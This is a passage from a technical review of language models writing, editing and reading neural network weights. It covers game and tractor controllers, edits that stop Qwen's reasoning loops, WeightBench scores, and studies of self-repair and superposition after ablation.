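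The three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, where guessing would give about 10%. They recognised most of the 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. Comparing each image with the average image of every digit gave 82.0%, and training a network of the same design gave 96.7%. Both of those methods used 60,000 example images, whereas Astra relied on general knowledge of what digits look like, so its result is better than I would have guessed. Its errors come from missing details about how people write, which are in the images but which nobody has put into words.

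Science questions are an intermediate case, because a writer can state many of the facts they depend on. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, three language models could design any network for a multiple-choice test, and all three chose a table of facts over attention and MLP layers. One row encodes the sentence "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". The network compares the words of the question and each answer with the rows, and picks the answer that gives the best match.

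The best such table, which Claude Opus 5.5 improved over five generations, answered 54.4% of questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. Claude's attempts to write weights into existing architectures averaged 43.1%, and networks trained from scratch on 3,358 practice questions reached at most 32.7%. But a small pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the same questions, got 82.1%. The table contains only what Claude thought to write down, whereas the pretrained model had learned from vast amounts of text that no one had to sort into facts first.

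*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) reports that Sato and colleagues had Claude write networks that solve differential equations, and that these networks were exact only where Claude had built in a known solution.

Researchers can also train a network to write the weights. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, use a trained compiler that turns a description of a task, such as picking out the important lines in a log file, into a small set of added weights. This may suit vague tasks better, but the compiler learns which weights to write through gradient descent, and the method can work without anyone being able to explain them.

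### The case for writing weights anyway

The enthusiasts have a case, in large part because progress has been fast. A Breakout network written by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 1. Less than a year later, Astra averaged 457 in Goworek and colleagues' runs. As far as they can tell, nobody set out to teach Astra to do this, and the ability may be a side effect of training on long programming tasks. *WeightBench* (2026), a test set for this kind of work, likewise found that models can write working controllers from scratch. It would be rash to assume that results on digits will stay at 50%.

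Written networks might also be useful where people need to know why a model works. Mehta and colleagues used the method to predict activity in the visual cortex from images. Their written network computes 14 visual features, such as colour contrast and the curvature of outlines, and it predicted brain responses better than seven older interpretable models. In the higher visual areas, its correlation was 0.317, against 0.256 for the best of those models. A standard regression still fitted the last step to brain data. Neuroscientists may find a list of 14 computations more useful than better predictions from a network that no one can interpret.

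Another argument for written weights, from *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), is that one can check them number by number and then use them a billion times without calling the language model again. The same is true of an ordinary program, and Lehmann's written networks ran more slowly than the Python players.

Oksanen's tractor is the most practical example so far. The controller has 253 weights and has to allow for a delay of almost half a second before the wheels begin to respond. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable each started from a network whose weights were all zero, with a description of the tractor, some control theory and 25 simulated test drives. Both wrote controllers that worked, while an evolutionary search with the same number of test drives found no working controller. The written controllers then steered a real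 tractor without anyone intervening, with errors about as large as those of a standard method that aims for a point further along the path.

Gradient descent produced a more accurate controller but needed far more simulation. Oksanen also found that the written controllers were good starting points for gradient descent, a benefit Lehmann looked for and didn't find. The tractor network may be easier to train because it is tiny and has no block that repeats 128 times. One can also measure a steering error at every moment, whereas the only feedback from Lehmann's games was success or failure.

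## Can a language model repair a trained network by editing its weights?

A repair has to preserve whatever already works in a network, which isn't a concern when writing a network from all-zero weights. Takehi and colleagues tried repairs on a small network that drives a simulated car and then on a language model, and reported them in the same blog post as Astra's game players. Other researchers repeated and extended these experiments within weeks. Nearly all the evidence dates from November 2026 and appears in preprints that have not yet been peer reviewed, and many of the results come from single runs.

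### Small controllers

The simulated car drove into a ramp and stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the 171,664 weights in the car's network in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Kundu describes the edit as a separate path through a few neurons in each layer. The path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the trained network then drives as before.

For the replication, Kundu gave Claude two other networks that had learned the wrong habit. Kundu had trained one of them to play MountainCar by rewarding it for moving right, so it pushed right at every step instead of rocking back and forth, and never reached the flag. Claude saw the weights, the game's source code and one recorded episode, and had to propose an edit without being able to test it. All five attempts worked, with success rates of 99.9% or 100%.

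Claude's diagnosis was correct. The output layer favoured pushing right whatever the car was doing, and the engine's force of 0.001 can't overcome gravity's 0.0025. But the edits made little use of the diagnosis. Each one turned a neuron into the velocity switch tanh(1000v) and connected it strongly to the outputs. Claude also used this switch when it wrote a MountainCar network from scratch. Four of the five edits also cut the other neurons off from the output. The best edit changed only 1.5% of the weights and left the old neurons connected, but the new signal outweighed them by a margin of 100, so they no longer affected the choice.

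The other network played LunarLander and had learned to hover without ever landing. Claude noted in all five replies that the network held its vertical speed at zero and almost ignored its height. Kundu confirmed this by measuring the network's preference for firing the main engine, which changed by 27.7 for each unit of vertical speed and by only 2.0 for each unit of height. Claude disconnected the learned neurons and put in the same remembered controller it had used to write a LunarLander network from scratch, rather than making the existing network respond more to height. With the best edit, which changed 19.2% of the weights, the network landed between the flags in 85.6% of episodes, slightly more than the remembered controller's 80.3%.

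Nine of the ten edits were therefore replacement controllers that switched off the learned units, and the tenth overrode them. The edits were effective, and Claude couldn't have found them by search because it couldn't run anything. But they are weak evidence of specificity, since almost nothing of the trained network was left to preserve. The ramp car is better evidence of repair, but it is only one network.

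### Qwen's endless loops

There is no textbook method for generating language, so anyone who wants to improve a language model by editing its weights has to keep most of them. Takehi and colleagues chose Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often gets stuck repeating sentences that begin with "Wait" until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit and it scored 7.9%.

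Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, but could not use gradients. It traced the loops to a single direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. Each of these MLPs has 3,584 neurons, and each neuron adds a vector of 1,024 numbers to the stream. Astra removed the direction from the vectors of 64 neurons in each layer, which edited 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. This is the same kind of edit as replacing W by (I − vvᵀ)W, but limited to 64 columns in each of two matrices.

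The model's score on MATH-500 rose to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%. When Kundu tested the unedited model, every MATH-500 answer it finished was correct. Its low score came from its failure to stop, so the increase doesn't mean that Qwen became six times better at mathematics.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, retested Astra's published edit and got 49.5% on MATH-500, which confirms the edit's effect. It is less certain that Astra would find the edit again, because Takehi and colleagues report only one search for each practice budget, and the searches with 10 and 25 batches reached only 12.3% and 14.1%.

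### A different edit with a similar result

Kundu gave Claude the same model and tests. Claude noticed the loops in its first practice batch, but it left layers 15 and 19 alone and edited the weights that produce the model's output. Before choosing a token, the model rescales the residual stream one last time, and the output layer turns the result into a score for every token. Claude reduced this final rescaling, which shrinks all the scores. It then lowered the scores for "Wait" further and raised the score for the marker that ends the reasoning. With 50 practice batches, Claude changed 6,144 weights in total, less than a twentieth as many as Astra did.

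The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, GSM8K (school word problems) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). The last column gives the percentage of MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, MIT test | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| Astra, 10 batches | 12.3 | 25.7 | 49.0 | 87.2 |
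| Astra, 25 batches | 14.1 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 86.4 |
| Astra, 50 batches | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |
| Unedited, Kundu's test | 6.7 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 93.3 |
| Claude, 10 batches | 51.4 | 67.4 | 48.9 | 39.1 |
| Claude, 25 batches | 55.2 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 |
| Claude, 50 batches | 58.1 | 68.2 | 54.2 | 32.7 |
| Last rescaling × 0.6 only | 22.1 | 42.7 | 45.8 | 76.9 |
| Last rescaling × 0.68 only | 20.9 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 79.0 |

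The last two rows are a control for temperature, a setting that determines how random the choice of token is. A model picks each token with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose "Wait" scores 1.2 points more than some other token. At T = 0.6, which both studies used, "Wait" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other token. If an edit multiplies all scores by 0.6, the lead shrinks to 0.72 and "Wait" is only e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as likely, which is what the unedited model would do at T = 1. Part of Claude's edit therefore does something that a user can do by changing a setting. (It also strengthens a second setting, which discourages the model from reusing tokens.)

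Kundu measured the effect of the last rescaling by applying only that change. It raised the MATH-500 score to 22.1% or 20.9%, about a third of the full gain, and accounted for about half of the gain on GSM8K and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. More randomness breaks up exact repetition, but the model then tends to ramble. Setting the rescaling to 0.6 with no other change cut the share of MATH-500 answers that ended in a loop from 89.7% to 27.7%, but 76.9% of answers still ran into the length limit. The changes to "Wait" and the end marker helped the model stop and added another 29 to 37 points on MATH-500.

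The loops also depend on other settings. With its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen never looped in 256 answers. Those answers covered only four easy questions, so they don't show how well the model would score with reasoning off, but a user with this problem should probably try changing the settings before editing the weights.

Claude considered removing an internal direction, as Astra had, but decided against it. The obvious way to find such a direction is to compare the activations in looping answers with those in finished ones. Claude objected that the difference also reflects how hard the problems were and how the model normally reasons. That seems right, and Astra's direction could have the same problem.

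Two such different edits can stop the same loop because a loop depends on many conditions. An editor can weaken whatever pushes the model towards repetition, or make the loop easier to leave. As with edits to facts, an edit that works in one place doesn't show that the fault was there. Claude did correctly explain what its edit would do, and described the rescaling as a change in temperature. But that explanation relied on textbook knowledge of how language models choose tokens, and didn't require Claude to find out why Qwen loops.

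### Why Gemma did not improve

Both studies also tested edits meant to improve Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller Google model that rarely gets stuck. In the MIT experiment, the model scored 6.8% on MATH-500 before editing and between 7.0% and 7.7% with Astra's four edits. Kundu's version fell from 9.2% to 8.3% after 25 batches, a difference small enough to be chance. Claude's final edit in that study changed only the temperature.

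Most of Gemma's answers are complete but wrong. Removing an obstacle can't help if the model has no correct solution to finish, so a better score would require better reasoning. *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (2026) distinguishes helping a model finish a solution it can already compute from changing the calculation itself. The edits to Qwen seem to do the first, and the failure on Gemma suggests that the second is much harder, though the evidence comes from only one small model and a few searches.

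### Sixteen searches on two models

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*. They had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B for seven kinds of task, with up to 50 requests to run the model in each search. Astra was not allowed to edit the final rescaling, the output layer or the token vectors, which ruled out most of Claude's method.

The table shows percent accuracy on questions Astra had not seen. An asterisk means Astra kept the original weights instead of the edited ones.

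| Test | 0.8B before | 0.8B edited | 9B before | 9B edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 97.7 | 97.4* |
| IFEval | 21.4 | 58.1 | 89.3 | 91.1 |
| SciBench (science problems) | 1.4 | 18.5 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 25.3 | 29.7 | 80.1 | 81.1* |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.2 | 35.1* | 82.9 | 82.2* |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.6 | 10.8* | 34.6 | 33.5* |
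| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Including two more searches on MATH-500, Astra kept the original weights in six of 16 searches. The gains on the 9B model were small. Hu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model has less room for improvement, which is clearly true of a model that already scores 97.7%. But the 9B model also improved little on MedXpertQA and SciCode, where it had plenty of room, and the 0.8B model improved little on MedXpertQA and MMLU-Pro, where it had even more. These results fit the idea that editing helps when something prevents a model from using what it knows.

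Transfer between tasks also suggests that the edits help by getting the model out of loops. The edit for mathematics raised the 0.8B model's SciBench score by 20.1 points, more than the 17.1 points from the edit that Astra made for SciBench. The mathematics edit also raised the IFEval score by 12.2 points. Getting out of loops would help with all three tasks, while a better grasp of algebra wouldn't help a model follow IFEval instructions such as keeping to a word limit.

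The three searches on MATH-500, which all changed the MLP in the model's last layer, show how much the gain depends on luck. The first changed 1,023 weights in one neuron's output vector and gained 29 points. The second changed about a million weights and gained 5, and the third changed about two million and gained 27. Any one of these results alone could have misled readers about how well the method works, and most other results in this field come from a single search.

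Practice scores also predicted test results poorly. Astra's best edit for SciCode raised the 0.8B model from 11% to 50% in practice but did not improve its score on the real test. For the 9B model, the best mathematics edit gained 30 points in practice and lost a fraction of a point on MATH-500. One likely reason is that when many edits are tried on small sets of questions, the highest score is usually due partly to luck. The practice questions also differed from the test questions, so an edit might help with one kind and not the other. Astra often dropped a promising edit after retesting it and finding a smaller gain.

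### Writing examples into the weights

Many models can do a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite, if the prompt includes examples. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* describes an attempt to edit a model's weights so that it can do such tasks without the examples. The researchers gave four editors 16 examples of a task and let them run the target model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, up to 50 times. The six tasks included opposites, capitals, translation into French and adding 7.

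The editors often found the same solution without being told about it, which was to write the effect of prompt examples into the weights. Examples in a prompt shift the residual stream at the last token by roughly the same vector whatever the question is. An editor can measure this shift and write it into an MLP neuron. The neuron's input vector responds to the format of the prompt, and its output vector adds the shift. The model then behaves much as if the examples were in the prompt. Adding this vector was the main strategy in 89 of the 138 runs that the researchers classified.

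Here the researchers could check which weights mattered. In 37 of 47 small edits, they kept only the part they could interpret, and the model was about as accurate as with the full edit. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can edit another through an interpretable mechanism. A short script that builds the same neuron automatically did almost as well as the editors on opposites and capitals, but scored 38% on translation and close to zero on arithmetic, so the editors were also adapting the construction to the task.

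In finished runs, models edited by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 88.5% and 90.4%, compared with 89.3% for the unedited model with examples in its prompt. Four kinds of fine-tuning scored between 86.5% and 88.2%. But Opus left several runs unfinished, and its average drops to 80.5% if those runs are counted. The editors also already knew the tasks and added their own examples. When limited to the original 16 examples, Astra fell to 81.0%, below all the fine-tuned models.

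The neuron responds to only one prompt format. When the prompt used a question-and-answer wording, the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples still got 89%. A model fine-tuned with an edit of about the same size got 48%. An editor who knows how the neuron works could have predicted this failure, so it is less worrying than an unexplained one, but users would still encounter it.

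Some edits did serious damage. In one variant, an editor received a description of the task and inputs without answers. For the two arithmetic tasks, it wrote circuits that worked on digits and gave the right answer for every unseen number. Each circuit took about ten million weights, and one of the edited models had a perplexity of 752,686 on ordinary text, worse than guessing every token at random.

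The target model could already do most of these tasks when shown examples, so the usual edit made an existing ability available without examples. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) claim to install new abilities in language, navigation and image recognition. Their language model writes a program that computes the edit from a network's weights. Rerunning the program on a separately trained network works, but copying the edit into that network does not. A possible explanation is that separately trained networks represent the same features along different directions, and the program can find those directions in each network.

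### How much of this is search?

Astra and Claude both used practice scores to help choose their Qwen edits, so we need to know how much an editor that understood nothing could improve the model using such scores. Ling and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3.5-0.8B edit itself. The model read the names of its weight arrays and some of their values, then proposed changes such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. A fixed outer loop applied each change to a copy of the model, tested the copy on practice questions, and kept the change if the score improved.

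The best self-edited models scored 62.2% on GSM8K and 32.2% on MATH-500, up from 11.8% and 7.0%. One model reached 24.2% on MATH-500 after changing only 16 numbers, which control how fast information from earlier input fades in the first layer. These were the best of many runs. Runs the researchers picked in advance gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

Qwen's edits showed little understanding of the network. Its best GSM8K score without further rounds, 61.0%, came from an edit that multiplied one block of weights by −1.979 and added −1.979 to another. The stated reason was to undo an earlier multiplication by that number, but that would have required division, and Qwen had just read the number as the average of some other weights. The full explanation for another successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11." When the list of weight arrays began with layer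 0, 62% of the valid edits were to that layer.

Ling and colleagues then replaced Qwen with a program that picked edits at random. In the simpler of their two set-ups, the best random search scored 32.8% on GSM8K and the best self-editing run scored 31.9%. On MATH-500, with the same number of tries, random search found no improvement while self-editing reached 17.3%, so Qwen's proposals had some value. Most single random edits had no measurable effect or did harm, but 24 of the 352 tried on GSM8K improved the score by more than chance would explain.

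Besides Astra's edit that removes a direction, Takehi and colleagues published a simpler one that sets 256 columns of an attention matrix to zero. When Ling and colleagues tested the simpler edit on MATH-500, it scored 13.8%, about the same as the best single random edit, which scored 14.0%. The edit that removes a direction scored 49.5%, far above anything that random search or Qwen found. But its 66.9% on GSM8K was only about six points above the score Qwen reached with a lucky multiplication. A large gain on GSM8K is therefore no evidence that the editor understood the model, when the model's main problem is that it doesn't stop.

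Most of the serious attempts combine analysis with search. In Hu and colleagues' main MATH-500 run, Astra used 32 of its 50 requests to generate answers and 18 to examine internal activations. It first diagnosed the fault, then tried various components, and finally ran controls on the edits that looked promising. A human researcher would work in much the same way. But a final score doesn't show which part of the process produced it.

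### Do the editors understand what they read?

To test reading weights separately from editing them, one can ask a language model what a network does without letting it run the network. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, including some trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs with ten classes. In the dataset's well-known class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Claude found this division in the weights and named the dataset.

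Ahmed then changed the order, so that the vehicles were at outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still saw that these four outputs belonged together, which it could only have learned from the weights. But it gave them their names from the standard order, and every one was wrong. For example, it labelled output 2 as birds when it was aeroplanes. An editor who made the same mistake and tried to improve the network's recognition of birds would change how it recognises aeroplanes.

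In another control, Ahmed scrambled the weights within each array, which reduced the network's accuracy to 7.8%. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, but its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. This seems to conflict with Kundu's control, in which Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks. The likely explanation is that Claude recognised the standard range of starting values in the untrained networks, which a scrambled network doesn't have. Kundu's control therefore shows that Claude can recognise fresh weights, but not that it can tell whether a set of weights computes anything. Both of Ahmed's controls were single runs.

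Kundu also found that Claude was better at identifying a network's structure than its meaning. Claude received the middle layers of three small text models, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. In all 15 attempts, it found the main induction head by multiplying weight matrices, without being told how. When asked which language the model was trained on, it answered "English" all 15 times. Astra had got all six of its attempts right in a similar MIT experiment, so this weakness may not apply to every model.

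Many edits depend on a network's structure. Someone can disable an induction head, for example, without knowing what language the model was trained on. Networks written by a language model are also much easier to read, as Goworek and colleagues showed when they had one turned back into an equivalent program. Editing is difficult when the network was trained and nobody has labelled what its features mean.

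The two studies got opposite results on sycophancy. Both used pairs of fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M models, and the editor had to say which model in each pair was sycophantic. From the weights alone, Astra was wrong in all four attempts. Claude was right in all six.

Kundu's version was probably easier because Claude also had the token vectors and the vocabulary, so it could work out which tokens each attention head would copy. Kundu had trained the sycophantic models to repeat the user's suggested answer, often a letter from A to D, and Claude looked for heads that copy such letters. It is unclear from the MIT report whether Astra could have done the same. There were also only three pairs of models in Kundu's version, and Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the six successes are closer to three independent ones. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

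Both editors identified the sycophantic model in every pair once they could see which tokens its heads attended to on the editors' own prompts. The heads that Claude named after seeing attention patterns did attend more to the user's suggestion, each ranking first or second among the model's 72 heads on this measure. The heads it named from the weights alone failed the same check, although they might still copy the suggestion in the way Claude claimed. A few observations of a running network seem to be as useful as a great deal of weight reading for finding sycophancy, but neither study tested whether the editors could remove it.

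### Possible and impossible repairs

*WeightBench* compares editors on 42 tasks in five groups, with strict limits on how often they may run the network. It scores each edit by multiplying the improvement on the task by penalties for loss of other abilities, changed weights and computation. A 10% loss of other abilities reduces the score by a fifth, and using the full allowance for either changed weights or computation reduces it by a tenth. For example, an edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement, causes a 10% loss of other abilities and uses half of each allowance scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.43.

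| Task group | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Repairing networks | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Writing networks | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

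On WeightBench, the best models were much better at writing small networks than at repairing existing ones, and none came close to gradient descent at repairing a language model. In the Qwen experiments, Kundu let Claude see answers to between 640 and 3,200 practice problems, whereas WeightBench is designed to prevent that kind of trial and error. This difference may explain why the WeightBench results look worse.

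GPT-6.1-sol skipped the four tasks about reasoning loops, so its repair score isn't directly comparable with the others. GPT-6.1-sol and DeepSeek had one run per task, while the Claude models had two. The benchmark automatically gives zero to any run suspected of breaking the rules, and nobody has yet reviewed those runs, so all the scores are lower bounds. For half of the tasks, the researchers' own solution used information that the editors didn't have, so a good solution may exist that the editors couldn't find under the rules.

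The group on impossible edits tests whether the editor can recognize the difference seen between Qwen and Gemma. Some requests require knowledge that the network never learned, while others are difficult but possible, and the editor should decline only the first kind. The Claude models scored about 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Methods such as ROME can insert a fact that a model never learned, so "impossible" here means impossible within WeightBench's tight limits on the size of the edit and its side effects.

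Editors do better when they can test an edit and see the result. Claude reported that its gain on Gemma was about zero, and Astra kept the original weights in six of Hu and colleagues' searches. Both did so after testing edits that failed. WeightBench's editors had much less opportunity to test theirs.

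## Why do edits based on a known circuit fail or spread?

An edit can go wrong even if the editor correctly understands what a circuit does. Sometimes the behaviour hardly changes, because the rest of the network compensates for the edit. In other cases the behaviour changes as planned, but the edit also alters other behaviours that depend on the same weights or directions. The account of the circuit may also be wrong or incomplete, and the usual tests don't always reveal this.

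### Deleting one feature damages others

Superposition is the simplest reason why an edit spreads. Suppose a layer has two dimensions but represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (−0.5, 0.87)
- c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine between any two of these directions is −0.5. Deleting a removes everything along (1, 0), which sets the first number to zero. This also turns b into (0, 0.87) and c into (0, −0.87). A later layer that measures b along its original direction used to get 1 when only b was active, and now gets 0.75. When b and c are both active, their sum used to be (−1, 0) and is now (0, 0), so later layers can't detect either feature.

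The deletion does this harm even on inputs where a is absent. Clamping a to zero with a sparse autoencoder could avoid this, but no fixed matrix can. Since a = −(b + c), any matrix that leaves b and c unchanged also leaves a unchanged.

Real layers are much wider, so most overlaps are smaller. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, and deleting one removes only about 0.02% of the other's squared length. Features with related meanings probably overlap more. If so, deleting a feature is most likely to damage others close to it in meaning, and a specificity test that uses only unrelated tasks would miss the damage.

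### Later layers make up for the loss

When someone removes part of a network, later parts often change their output and restore some of what was lost. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played.

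For each attention layer, they measured its direct effect, how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and recorded how far the score fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may also depend on that output.

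Part of the reason was that a later attention layer began to contribute more to the same answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less once the earlier attention layer had stopped raising it. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. They were also quite regular, and at layer 23 of 32 a straight line from direct effect to response explained 92% of the variation.

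Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, can't be the general explanation for self-repair, because Chinchilla was trained without it and still shows self-repair. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout was the cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens when single attention heads are removed while a model processes ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is the self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

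Rescaling the residual stream just before the output may have accounted for 30% of this repair. Suppose the final stream is (8, 6), which has length 10, and the first number is the score of the right token. Removing a head that contributed (4, 0) leaves (4, 6), which has length 7.2. Rescaling this to length 10 gives about (5.5, 8.3). The score has fallen by 2.5 instead of 4, although no other component changed its output.

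Self-repair matters most to an editor who wants to remove a behaviour. In a task called indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as we would expect from the heads' separate effects.

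### Finding the backups before editing

A backup head may have almost no effect in the intact model, so it looks like an irrelevant one. To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A head with a large effect both times ranks low because it already mattered in the intact model.

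A test of this method used GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had already identified the eight backup heads. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When three other heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which circuit is missing. An editor still has to know the main circuit first, and may have to repeat the search if the backups have their own backups.

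In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some later units constantly push against a component's signal, and that removing the component ends this opposition without switching anything on. They tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion weights that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict.

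The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps, from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured what 81 later units contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution depended reliably on the step, and it roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, −1 when the neuron is given its value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The numbers own and γ are fixed for each unit, except that own has one value for true statements and another for false ones. If own = 1 and γ = −3, the unit contributes −2 normally, 1 at the halfway point and 4 at the opposite value. Someone who compared only −2 and 4 would think a backup had switched on. A unit with own = 3 and γ = −3 contributes nothing in the normal model, so this account can also cover heads that seem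 dormant.

Of the 68 units, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. The match between the direction a neuron writes and the direction a later unit reads, which can be computed from the weights alone, partly predicted the size of γ (rank correlation 0.73). Editors might use this to list the parts likely to respond before they change anything. But Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. Seven of ten heads they tested in GPT-2 Small's name circuit also followed the rule.

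### Repair depends on the model

Results about self-repair in a small model may not carry over to a large one. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, switched off the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models and compared the models where the heads' lost contribution was 0.5. In the smallest model (410 million weights), the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the model ended up slightly better than before. In the largest (12 billion), about 0.38 of the loss remained.

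Much of the difference came from heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give. In the smallest model, they reduced that name's lead by an amount equal to about 25% of the final lead, compared with 5% in the largest. The largest model therefore had less suppression to lift. If this holds for other behaviours, an edit that has little effect in a small model could do real damage in a large one, or could work there as intended.

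Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect in unedited models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, layers tend to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

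The next layer can oppose an edit that adds a vector to the stream in the same way. If it responds to an added vector Δ with −0.5Δ, half the edit survives, and a response of −Δ cancels it completely. For the strongest directions in a layer's output, responses near −Δ were the most common, though the next layer reinforced some directions instead. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering needs such large added vectors, and that editors could look for directions the next layer leaves unchanged, but they didn't test either idea. GPT-2, which many circuit studies use, doesn't show this pattern, so an editing method developed on GPT-2 may need changes before it works on Llama.

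### More than one explanation fits

Suppose neurons A and B both detect the same thing, and a later neuron responds if either is active. A circuit that contains only one of them reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so it passes the usual test of faithfulness. But an editor who finds the circuit with A and deletes A will see no change, because B still activates the later neuron.

The same problem arises with algorithms, as with the Clock and the Pizza. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

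Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, asked whether one can tell if two networks use the same algorithm. They wrote six transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two look for duplicates by counting. All six solve the same task, but the two kinds need different edits. An editor could make a counting network accept one repeated number by raising its limit on duplicates, but a sorting network has no such limit.

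Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each network and compared the networks' activations. Their similarity measure was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with Mary and John, it averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for that task.

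An editor could use such a measure to check whether a circuit found in a small model is likely to apply to a larger one. But it can't identify the shared algorithm, and on the name task it relied on circuits that other researchers had already found. If those circuits were wrong, the comparison might be wrong too.

### The circuit depends on how one looks for it

Li and Subramani found that removing one task's circuit often harms other tasks just as much. They also tested whether the same components matter from one example of a task to the next. For circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers, the same components mostly do matter. A median of 88.6% of the components that mattered for an example belonged to the task's common circuit under one circuit-finding method, and 78.4% under the other.

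In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Li and Subramani found that even removing only the components unique to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the intended one. Addition was the exception. Removing its unique components reduced the model's accuracy on addition by 95%, but also reduced its accuracy on other tasks by 25%.

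Circuits of single neurons had the opposite problem. They were specific to a task but varied between examples. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that sparse-autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples. So splitting a model into more meaningful units doesn't by itself give an editor a stable target.

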